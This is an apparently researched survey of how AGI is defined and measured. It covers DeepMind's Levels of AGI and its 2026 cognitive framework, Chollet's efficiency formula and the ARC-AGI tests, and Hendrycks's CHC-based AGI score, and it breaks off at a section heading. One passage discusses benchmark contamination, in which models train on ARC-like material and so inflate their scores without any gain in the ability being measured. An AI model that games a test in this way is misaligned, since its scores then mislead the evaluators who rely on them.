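# Defining and measuring artificial general intelligence: DeepMind's Levels, the ARC tests and Hendrycks's AGI score

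## Earlier definitions of AGI and DeepMind's Levels

People who use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly agree that it means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, but they differ over which tasks count, which people the AI has to match, and how closely. Researchers looking at the same systems can say that AGI is imminent, that it arrived years ago, or that it is impossible. It is often hard to tell how much of their disagreement is about the systems rather than the definition.

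Three attempts to define AGI in a measurable way use very different methods. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills, and built tests based on that idea. A team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a scale of levels in 2023. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a score modelled on the tests psychologists give to people. This section starts with DeepMind's scale because the team began by reviewing existing definitions.

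### The term and its rival meanings

Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. The term referred to systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could replace a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the same term in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Legg suggested it to Ben Goertzel, who used it as the title of a book. Legg and Goertzel later popularised a simpler definition of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

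Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term "artificial general intelligence" appealed to researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone whose research had a narrower aim.

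By 2023 there were many definitions of AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) review nine in *Position*, the paper that sets out DeepMind's "Levels of AGI". Three of the nine show how much the definitions can differ.

The oldest definition is Alan Turing's test of 1950, in which a person exchanges text with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. Morris and colleagues reject the test as a criterion for AGI because current language models already pass some versions and because it has mostly shown how easy people are to fool. They do keep Turing's idea of looking at what a machine can do and setting aside whether it thinks.

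OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This offers a way to measure progress in money. But some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional understanding, have no clear monetary value, and even a capable system earns nothing until somebody deploys it, which the law or public opinion may prevent.

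Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots were already general enough to count as AGI, because they could discuss almost any topic, work in several languages, handle images as well as text and pick up a new task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agree that these chatbots are broad, but they argue that a model that can attempt mathematics or code and often gets it wrong does not yet perform well enough for its breadth to count.

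Researchers need a benchmark to settle such a disagreement by measurement. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Benchmarks become less useful through saturation, when the best systems score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model that controls its inputs, the information it keeps between steps and the tools it can use.

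### Six principles and a grid

From their review Morris and colleagues draw six principles that they think any definition of AGI should meet.

1. Judge capabilities, not processes. A system need not think as people do, or be conscious. Science has no agreed way to detect consciousness in a machine, whereas anyone can check what the machine does.
2. Measure generality and performance together. Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system does at a given standard, and performance is how well it does each one compared with people. The 2023 chatbots had plenty of the first and too little of the second.
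3. Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so Morris and colleagues treat physical skill as a bonus. Metacognition covers such things as knowing when to ask for help and, a point they share with Chollet, learning new skills. They call it essential because no developer can prepare a system for every use in advance.
4. Look at potential, not deployment. If AGI had to be at work in the economy before it counted, legal and social obstacles would delay the label for reasons unrelated to the technology.
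5. Choose tasks with ecological validity, meaning tasks that resemble what people value in real life. Tests that a computer can score cheaply may miss the skills anyone would want from an AGI.
6. Describe a path and not a single finish line. The standard levels of driving automation gave carmakers and regulators a shared vocabulary, and Morris and colleagues want the same for AGI, with tests and known risks attached to each level.

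The grid is based on the second and sixth principles. Its rows are levels of performance, and its two columns are for narrow and general systems. Narrow systems are built for a clearly bounded task or set of tasks, while general ones cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples come from Morris and colleagues, who call their placement in the grid approximate.

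| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk (people do the work) |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini (2023 versions) |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | not yet achieved |
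| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | not yet achieved (artificial superintelligence) |

Morris and colleagues originally called Level 4 "Virtuoso". They renamed it "Exceptional" in a September 2025 revision, and older accounts of the scale still use the old name.

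From the Competent level upwards, the comparison group is adults who already have the skill in question. A system's English prose, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the bar much higher for some tasks than for others. The comparison group for writing a letter includes nearly every adult in an English-speaking country, while the group for proving theorems includes only people who can prove them, so even matching its middle is hard.

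To earn a rating as a general system, an AI must reach the stated performance on most cognitive tasks, so strength in one area can't make up for weakness elsewhere. If a system performed at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on coding, and coding made up 20 of 100 tasks, it would be rated Expert at coding. But if it were at the 40th percentile on the other 80, it would be only Emerging as a general system. Its average would be the 51st percentile, but Competent requires at least the 50th percentile on most tasks.

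The grid partly explains why people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Morris and colleagues place the Agüera y Arcas and Norvig view at Emerging AGI, Legg's original idea at Competent, and OpenAI's charter closer to Exceptional. Someone who says AGI arrived in 2023 and someone who says it is far off may agree about every fact but mean different levels by "AGI".

A separate scale of autonomy describes how people use a system, from no AI at all through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but doesn't make them advisable, so the owners of a very capable system may still choose to use it as a tool.

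### Ratings without a test

Morris and colleagues supply no list of test tasks because, they say, choosing one is too complex and needs too many points of view for a single paper. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks. In 2024, Morris told Scientific American that finding the right tasks was still "an active area of research".

"Levels of AGI" also doesn't set a pass mark. Its grid requires "most" tasks, but its discussion of a future benchmark puts the expected share very high, though probably below 100%, because individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. A system that reached the median on 60% of tasks would be Competent by the first standard but fall far short of the second.

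The ratings in the grid are therefore expert judgements. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding, and Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. Those ratings were sensible, but they were not based on a count of tasks. Morris and colleagues also do not always use the right comparison group. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. By their own rule, they should compare it with skilled illustrators, and placing it at the 90th percentile of that group is a much bolder claim.

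Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected in 2025 that the Levels divide generality into only two categories, narrow and general, and proposed five levels of generality based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). The objection seems right, since Morris and colleagues define generality as a range but then record it as a yes or no. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing AGI definitions, credits the Levels with making generality explicit but finds the link between percentiles and levels underspecified. It also identifies a governance problem, because the choice of benchmarks, the certification of systems and any later revision all remain tied to DeepMind, which builds some of the systems in question.

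The 2025 revision of the Levels changed a label but left the 2023 ratings as they were, and DeepMind does not appear to have placed any later system on the grid. The old ratings are out of date. Morris and colleagues had put mathematics at Emerging. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind report co-written by Legg, lists an AI-constructed proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The report still treats human-level AGI as a future development, perhaps a decade away or less.

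In the 2025 Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, Legg described current systems as superhuman in language and knowledge but fragile in reasoning, visual understanding and learning on the job. He gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legg told the Financial Times in September 2026 that others' announcements of AGI's arrival were premature.

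That remark does not imply a rating on the Levels. The institute that Legg co-directs defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, and according to its launch essay, today's systems still fail at some basic tasks. A system could fall short of that definition and still reach the median of skilled adults on most tasks, which is all that Competent AGI requires. The Levels don't include a task list, so nobody can tell from them alone whether the best systems of 2026 meet that requirement.

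### The cognitive framework of 2026

In March 2026, DeepMind tried to supply the missing measurement. Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe from the earlier paper, start from the mental abilities that let people cope with the world and ask how an AI system compares with people on each. Hendrycks and colleagues had taken their categories from a single theory of human abilities, Cattell-Horn-Carroll, whereas this paper draws more loosely on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Burnell and colleagues also criticize earlier benchmarks for not covering all of human cognition and not comparing systems with people robustly.

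They identify ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and the suppression of habitual responses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Each faculty divides into more specific abilities. Metacognition, for instance, includes confidence calibration, the ability to judge how likely one's answer is to be right. As in the Levels, only results matter, not the mechanism that produces them.

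Testing then proceeds in three stages. First, the system attempts a broad set of tasks for every faculty. The tasks should be private, so that their answers cannot have been in the system's training data. They should also vary in format and difficulty, and include some that are easy for people but hard for machines. An independent party should audit the tasks and results. Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Third, the testers calculate what percentage of the human sample the system beats in each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles.

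Burnell and colleagues depart from the Levels in two important ways. They compare systems with a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whether or not those adults have the skill being tested. This lowers the bar for specialist tasks. Most adults cannot program, for example, so a system that writes simple working code may well beat the median adult while trailing far behind the median programmer. They also raise the bar for the whole profile, because they hold that a lag in even one faculty shows that a system lacks the generality of human intelligence. The Levels' wording, "most tasks", could allow such a lag.

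Burnell and colleagues still set no pass mark for AGI. They say that a system above the human median in all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real situations, and that one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. They do not call either system AGI, and they ask for further scrutiny of the second before anyone draws conclusions. They also leave open how to combine many task scores into one score per faculty. A simple average could hide a serious weakness in, say, visual counting behind good results in the rest of perception.

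The harness, meaning the software and tools around a model, also complicates measurement. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, tools included, because developers often do not disclose its inner workings and because people will use the whole system. They concede that the same model will then look more intelligent with better software around it. If a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Giving the human volunteers the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the test still does not measure memory.

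Burnell and colleagues present profiles only of hypothetical systems. Scoring a real system would require tests that did not yet exist, and they found the largest gaps in tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. DeepMind held a public contest to create tests for those five abilities on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the contest in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, with a prize pool of $200,000. Entries closed on 16 April, and the results came out on 1 June.

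*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes an entry that tests planning, in which models draw up staff rotas and a conventional program computes the best possible answer for comparison. The average score across all models fell from 81.5 out of 100 on small rotas to 28.6 on large ones. The top model, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 100 to 53.8. These models date from spring 2026 and have since been overtaken, but the test does show the rota size at which planning breaks down. However, it scores models against the best possible answer, and the percentiles used in DeepMind's Levels require a human sample.

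Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions, consists of simple games whose goal or rules may shift partway through. In one game, the model Claude Haiku spent five days building a farm that could no longer be finished in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and kept building. Five volunteers tried the harder set of games and found them trivial, but this was only a rough check, far short of the large representative sample in the protocol. One of the designers writes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* that a good score in a farming game may predict nothing about a real job, because decades of research connect human test scores with success at work, but little such research exists for language models.

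One of the four $25,000 grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. Commenters on the forum Hacker News called another winning entry "blatant AI slop", according to *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech. If the complaint is fair, it reflects badly on the judging but not on the other entries.

In November 2026 DeepMind released a benchmark that *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) presents as a test of reliability. It is relevant to the old objection to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that a system cannot yet do a task well enough if it succeeds only some of the time. The exam has 544 elementary questions in 136 families of four related items, such as reading off the colours of particular letters in a picture of a neon sign. To pass a family, a model has to get all four items right across repeated attempts. *Google DeepMind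 launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) gives results for 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of single questions correctly but passed only 85.6% of families on average.

Much of that drop follows from arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get four items in a row right only about 89% of the time. The types of error are more informative. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and paths or miscounted objects, which fits the weakness in visual understanding that Legg had described a year earlier. Under the March framework, this is evidence about one faculty, perception. To convert the pass rate into a point on a profile, a representative sample of adults would have to answer the same questions, which is the second stage of the protocol.

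## Intelligence as efficient learning: Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

DeepMind's scales rank AI systems by how well they do tasks. Four years before the scales appeared, François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this is the wrong thing to measure. He separates skill, which is what a system can already do, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it gains skills it lacks. A chess program, for example, can beat every living player and still be unable to learn draughts.

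On this view, skill at a fixed task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can bring a system to almost any standard with enough training examples or hand-written rules. The result then reflects the data and the programmers' work, and is little guide to how the system would cope with a task that nobody had prepared it for. Similarly, two students with the same exam mark aren't equally able if one studied for a week and the other for ten years.

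Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop later founded ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs tests based on this idea. Its overview, *ARC-AGI Series*, rejects economic definitions of AGI for the same reason and defines AGI as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans.

### The formula

Chollet's measure compares the ground a system covers with the help it had. For a single task, it is:

efficiency = GD / (P + E)

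GD is generalisation difficulty, P is priors (what the system knew beforehand) and E is experience (what it learned from while practising the task). All three are fractions of H(S), the length in bits of S, the shortest computer program that does the task to the required standard.

- GD = H(S | T) / H(S). T is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and H(S | T) is the number of extra bits needed to get from T to S. If the training examples give away the whole solution, GD is zero and the system earns no credit for finding it.
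- P is the fraction of S that the system already contained at the start, whether its designers built that in or earlier training supplied it.
- E is the fraction of S that the system receives as new, relevant information during practice. Information that it already had doesn't count again.

A system's intelligence is the average of this ratio over a chosen range of tasks. The full version also weights each task by how valuable the skill is. For each task, it sums the ratio over the courses of training that would produce the skill, weighting each course by its probability.

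As an invented example, suppose S is 1,000 bits long and the training examples supply 400 of them, so GD is 0.6. System A starts with 200 of the bits and receives 300 more in practice, so its ratio is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.2. System B starts with 800 and receives the other 200, so its ratio is 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6. Both end up equally skilled, but by this measure A is twice as intelligent on this task, because it worked out half of the solution itself.

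Nobody can calculate these values exactly. H is algorithmic complexity, and no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, because a shorter candidate may still be running and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever stop. Chollet therefore speaks of using a "computable approximation". Even approximating the values for a modern language model would be difficult, because someone would have to establish how much of each solution its training data had already supplied.

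*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, also questions Chollet's definition itself. It accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it.

### Puzzles that need only core knowledge

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet published with the definition, avoids the need for the calculation. Its designers try to keep P and E small and about the same for everyone, so differences in the number of puzzles solved should mostly reflect differences in efficiency.

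To limit priors, the puzzles require only "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for ideas that children have by about age four. These include that objects persist and can touch, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, and that small numbers of things can be counted. A test in English, by contrast, would favour anyone who had studied English. To limit experience, each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples.

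A puzzle consists of pairs of grids in ten colours, each grid at most 30 cells by 30. The solver usually sees three complete pairs, works out how the first grid in each becomes the second, and then has two attempts to produce the missing second grid of a new pair. In one of Chollet's samples, the first grid contains an incomplete pattern and the second contains the same pattern made symmetrical. There are no written instructions, so the solver has to infer from the examples that the pattern should be made symmetrical.

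Chollet listed weaknesses in ARC from the start. It does not measure the generalisation difficulty of its puzzles, it marks answers only right or wrong, and nobody had established its construct validity, meaning how well it measures what it is meant to measure. An ARC score is therefore a percentage of puzzles solved, and nobody can convert it into a value of his formula. Hendrycks and colleagues still use puzzles of this kind for one part of their AGI score.

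The first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. According to the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 913 teams entered the first contest in 2020, and the winner solved about 20% with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. In the announcement that Willison (2024) quotes, Chollet put GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but Chollet still called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase".

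ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes a test with the same grid format, a wider range of difficulty and fewer puzzles that near-trivial methods can solve. People take about 300 seconds to solve a typical puzzle, compared with 30 for the first set, and at least two untrained volunteers solved each puzzle. In May 2025, o3 scored 3% on the test.

ARC Prize also runs yearly contests on hidden puzzles, and entrants must publish their methods to win. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams took part that year and that the best scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2, far below the 85% needed for the grand prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% a year later. Yi-Chia Chen led with 91.25%, and *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Chen won the first grand prize.

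The most interesting entries by Chollet's definition may be ones that scored poorly. CompressARC, a prizewinner in 2025, is a tiny network with 76,000 parameters. It has no prior training and learns each puzzle from that puzzle's examples alone. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Its priors are close to zero, apart from what its designers built into the network's structure. By Chollet's formula, it might therefore compare well with a far larger model that solved several times as many puzzles, although the percentages don't show this.

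### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a handful of controls, such as arrow-like keys, an undo key and a way to click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

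To measure human performance, ARC Prize brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. About ten people tried each game once, without having seen it before, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best player's number of actions, which a single lucky choice could distort.

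An AI's score for a level is calculated by dividing the human baseline by the AI's number of actions and squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI also takes 10, it scores 100%. If it takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. In official runs, ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human count, which is 50 actions in this example. Finishing on the 50th action would earn 4%.

The squaring is meant to penalise blind trial and error. Without it, a model that needed twice as many actions as a person would still get half marks. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels, a model that fails the last one can score at most 66.7%. Only actions that change the game count, so a model can do any amount of reasoning between moves without lowering its score.

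This brings the test closer to the formula than the grids were, because the number of actions roughly measures E, the experience a system needs to acquire the skill. The test still doesn't measure P, the system's prior knowledge, and ARC Prize relies on the games being new to everybody.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported launch scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that these figures are not on the same scale. The human figure means that at least a few people finished each game, but individual players often failed. ARC Prize's own counts for the 25 public games add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All 10 players finished one game, while only 2 of 14 finished another. The forum user momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, complained that this method guarantees high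 human scores and penalizes anything below them.

The complaint is a fair criticism of the slogan, but it doesn't change the launch result much, since models scored under 1% on games in which most people made real progress. The complaint matters more now that models score near 100%. The baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck, so a model that matches it on every level is doing better than a typical member of the public.

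### The scores and the two harnesses

The table combines the official scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, earlier figures for o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the separate harness results for the two Astra models.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
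| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard harness, 99.9% provider adapter |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard harness, 100% provider adapter |

ARC-AGI-1 is saturated, with ten models released since June 2026 all scoring 98.5%. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to nearly full marks in under six months, although how high a model scored depended on the harness.

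ARC Prize originally allowed no harness on its official leaderboard. It had hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games and then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the same model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such software mostly encodes its designers' knowledge of particular games.

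By September ARC Prize was reporting scores for two setups, described in its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter.

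ARC Prize argues that the standard harness treats every developer's model alike and that a future AGI ought to manage with it. The argument for the adapter is that human players keep their train of thought from one move to the next. The adapter also contains no hints about the games, so the objection to the Duke harness doesn't apply to it.

The detailed results help to explain the gap. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. This suggests that Astra could work out the games but was poor at retaining what it had worked out. That is a limitation, since deciding what to write down is part of learning, but it is much narrower than being unable to learn an unfamiliar game.

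With the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems began to finish the games.

The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra had 100% in ARC Prize's results and Claude Fable 5.2 had 97.72%. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in two newsletters that month that, on the standard harness, Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%.

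Astra was expensive compared with people. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its volunteers roughly $13 per game attempted and another $5 for each win. Chollet's formula has no term for money or computing, so the expense doesn't lower Astra's intelligence as he defines it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC research, found that cost efficiency differed more than a thousandfold between systems with similar scores.

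### Practice, closed games and moving targets

The most serious objection comes from ARC Prize itself. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning included the phrases "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the correct ARC colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only the numbers and never mentioned ARC. Chollet and colleagues infer that the model had seen a lot of ARC material in training. They call the problem knowledge-dependent overfitting. A model that can reason a little may do well on hidden puzzles because it was trained on so many similar ones.

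A developer can produce that practice automatically by having a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The model can repeat this millions of times. In Chollet's terms, the developer has raised P, and the score rises without any gain in intelligence, even if no hidden puzzle has leaked.

The Gemini example is only one piece of evidence, and Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell how much the effect adds to scores or whether developers intended it. But it undermines the argument for using ARC in place of the formula, since that argument requires priors to be small and roughly equal. *PotARCin* (2026) instead is designed to test whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse on closely related problems, or has only produced the right grid once.

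ARC-AGI-3 was partly a response to this problem. ARC Prize made the private games deliberately unlike the public ones, and says it will discount systems prepared specially for the test "to the extent possible". This makes practice less useful, but developers can still generate large numbers of vaguely similar games, and outside testers can't inspect what a closed model trained on. GPT-6 Astra's result is good evidence that the model can learn games of this kind with very little experience. But its amount of prior practice is unknown, so nobody can say how intelligent it is by Chollet's definition.

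A second limitation is that the games are small and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite win. ARC Prize accepts that the games do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". For example, people starting a new job have to deal with unclear goals and colleagues who change their minds, which no ARC game includes.

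Critics can also complain that ARC Prize replaces each test as soon as AI beats it. The foundation answers that it does this by design, because the series is meant to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people. It had said before GPT-6 Astra launched that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, and it did not join those who called the model AGI at launch. Chollet proposed a stopping point in December 2024, saying that AGI will have arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

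That is a reasonable reply to the charge of moving the goalposts, because the goal has stayed the same since 2024 even though the tests have changed. But this goal makes AGI hard to confirm. One easy task that defeats the best systems shows that the gap remains, but if designers can't find such a task, they might only lack imagination. For now such tasks still exist. In November 2026, the best models got elementary questions about pictures wrong in DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam.

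ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities and then uses them to improve itself further. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* already refers to ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. Such a test would be harder to reconcile with the rule that tasks should be easy for ordinary people, as completing a symmetrical pattern is. Few people produce important new ideas, so a panel of ten volunteers would be a poor baseline.

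## Hendrycks's AGI score, based on tests of human abilities

Psychologists have tested people's mental abilities for more than a century, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies their methods to machines. It assesses which human abilities a system has and gives the result as a percentage, whereas Chollet focuses on how efficiently a system learns. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The 32 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about it, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped to develop the theory behind the score.

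Hendrycks and his colleagues define AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills, at least equal those of a well-educated adult. To decide which skills count, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which most major intelligence tests now follow at least loosely.

### From correlations to abilities

CHC theory comes from correlations between test scores. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that researchers have since found the same pattern across many populations, cultures and kinds of test.

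Scores on some tests correlate more strongly than scores on others. Suppose a thousand people take four tests, two that involve repeating lists and two that involve rotating shapes in the mind. The list tests correlate with each other at 0.7, and so do the shape tests, but any list test correlates with any shape test at only 0.3. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities, or factors, that would produce such a pattern. Here it would find one factor for lists and one for shapes. The correlation of 0.3 between list tests and shape tests suggests that all four tests also have something in common.

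Psychologists have used results from hundreds of tests to arrange mental abilities in a hierarchy. The bottom level consists of dozens of narrow abilities, such as associative memory, the ability to link two unrelated things. Narrow abilities that correlate with one another form broad abilities, such as working memory or visual processing. Reynolds (2025) puts their number at about 16 in *From Checklists to Clusters*. The top level is the general factor, g, which reflects what all the tests share and typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

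Psychologists disagree about what g is. Some think it is a real property of the brain, such as processing speed. Others follow Godfrey Thomson, who argued in 1916 that any two tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller mental processes, which would produce the correlations between test scores without any single cause.

### Ten domains, marked by hand

Hendrycks and colleagues take ten domains from the broad abilities and give each 10% of the total. A system that earns every point has an AGI score of 100%, their threshold for AGI. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

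| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognising letters to proofreading long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, finding rules, planning, understanding what others believe | 0 | 7 |
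| Working memory | holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge fluently and without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
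| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%, with one more point for working memory.

The definition is a list of task specifications with no dataset to run a model on, so a person has to set the tasks and judge the results. Hendrycks and colleagues supply examples and often a pass mark, and they encourage graders to use the best tests available. Passing a named benchmark is usually necessary for the points but not enough to earn them, because a developer may have trained the model on similar questions. Graders should also try reworded versions of the questions.

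For example, one point, which GPT-5 did not earn, depends on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player sorts cards that differ in colour, shape and number, and learns only whether each choice was right. The player must work out the rule from this feedback and notice when the rule changes without warning. A system earns the point if it makes fewer than 15 errors and has not simply memorised the test.

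Another point depends on remembering past conversations. The tester talks to the system, opens a new session about a week later and asks for a summary of what they discussed, or whether one subject came up before another. The test has no numerical pass mark, so the grader decides whether the answers are good enough. Some other memory tasks are stricter, such as recalling a list of 10 to 20 words with at least 90% accuracy after "48 hours' worth of experiences".

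Hand grading makes it harder to train a model for these tests than for a fixed benchmark, but it also makes the scores less certain. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals, and say readers can judge whether a grader's decisions are reasonable. They don't report how closely independent graders agree, a normal check in tests for people.

An AGI score is the share of available points that a system earns, not a ranking against a population like an IQ score. GPT-5's 57% therefore doesn't mean that it was 57% as intelligent as an adult, or that it beat 57% of adults. A typical graduate might not score 100%, because full marks require competition-level algebra, some multivariate calculus, musical judgement and a result in the top tenth of the population on a pattern-finding test. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person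 who has mastered everything tested, which is a higher standard than the wording of their definition suggests.

### The missing memory

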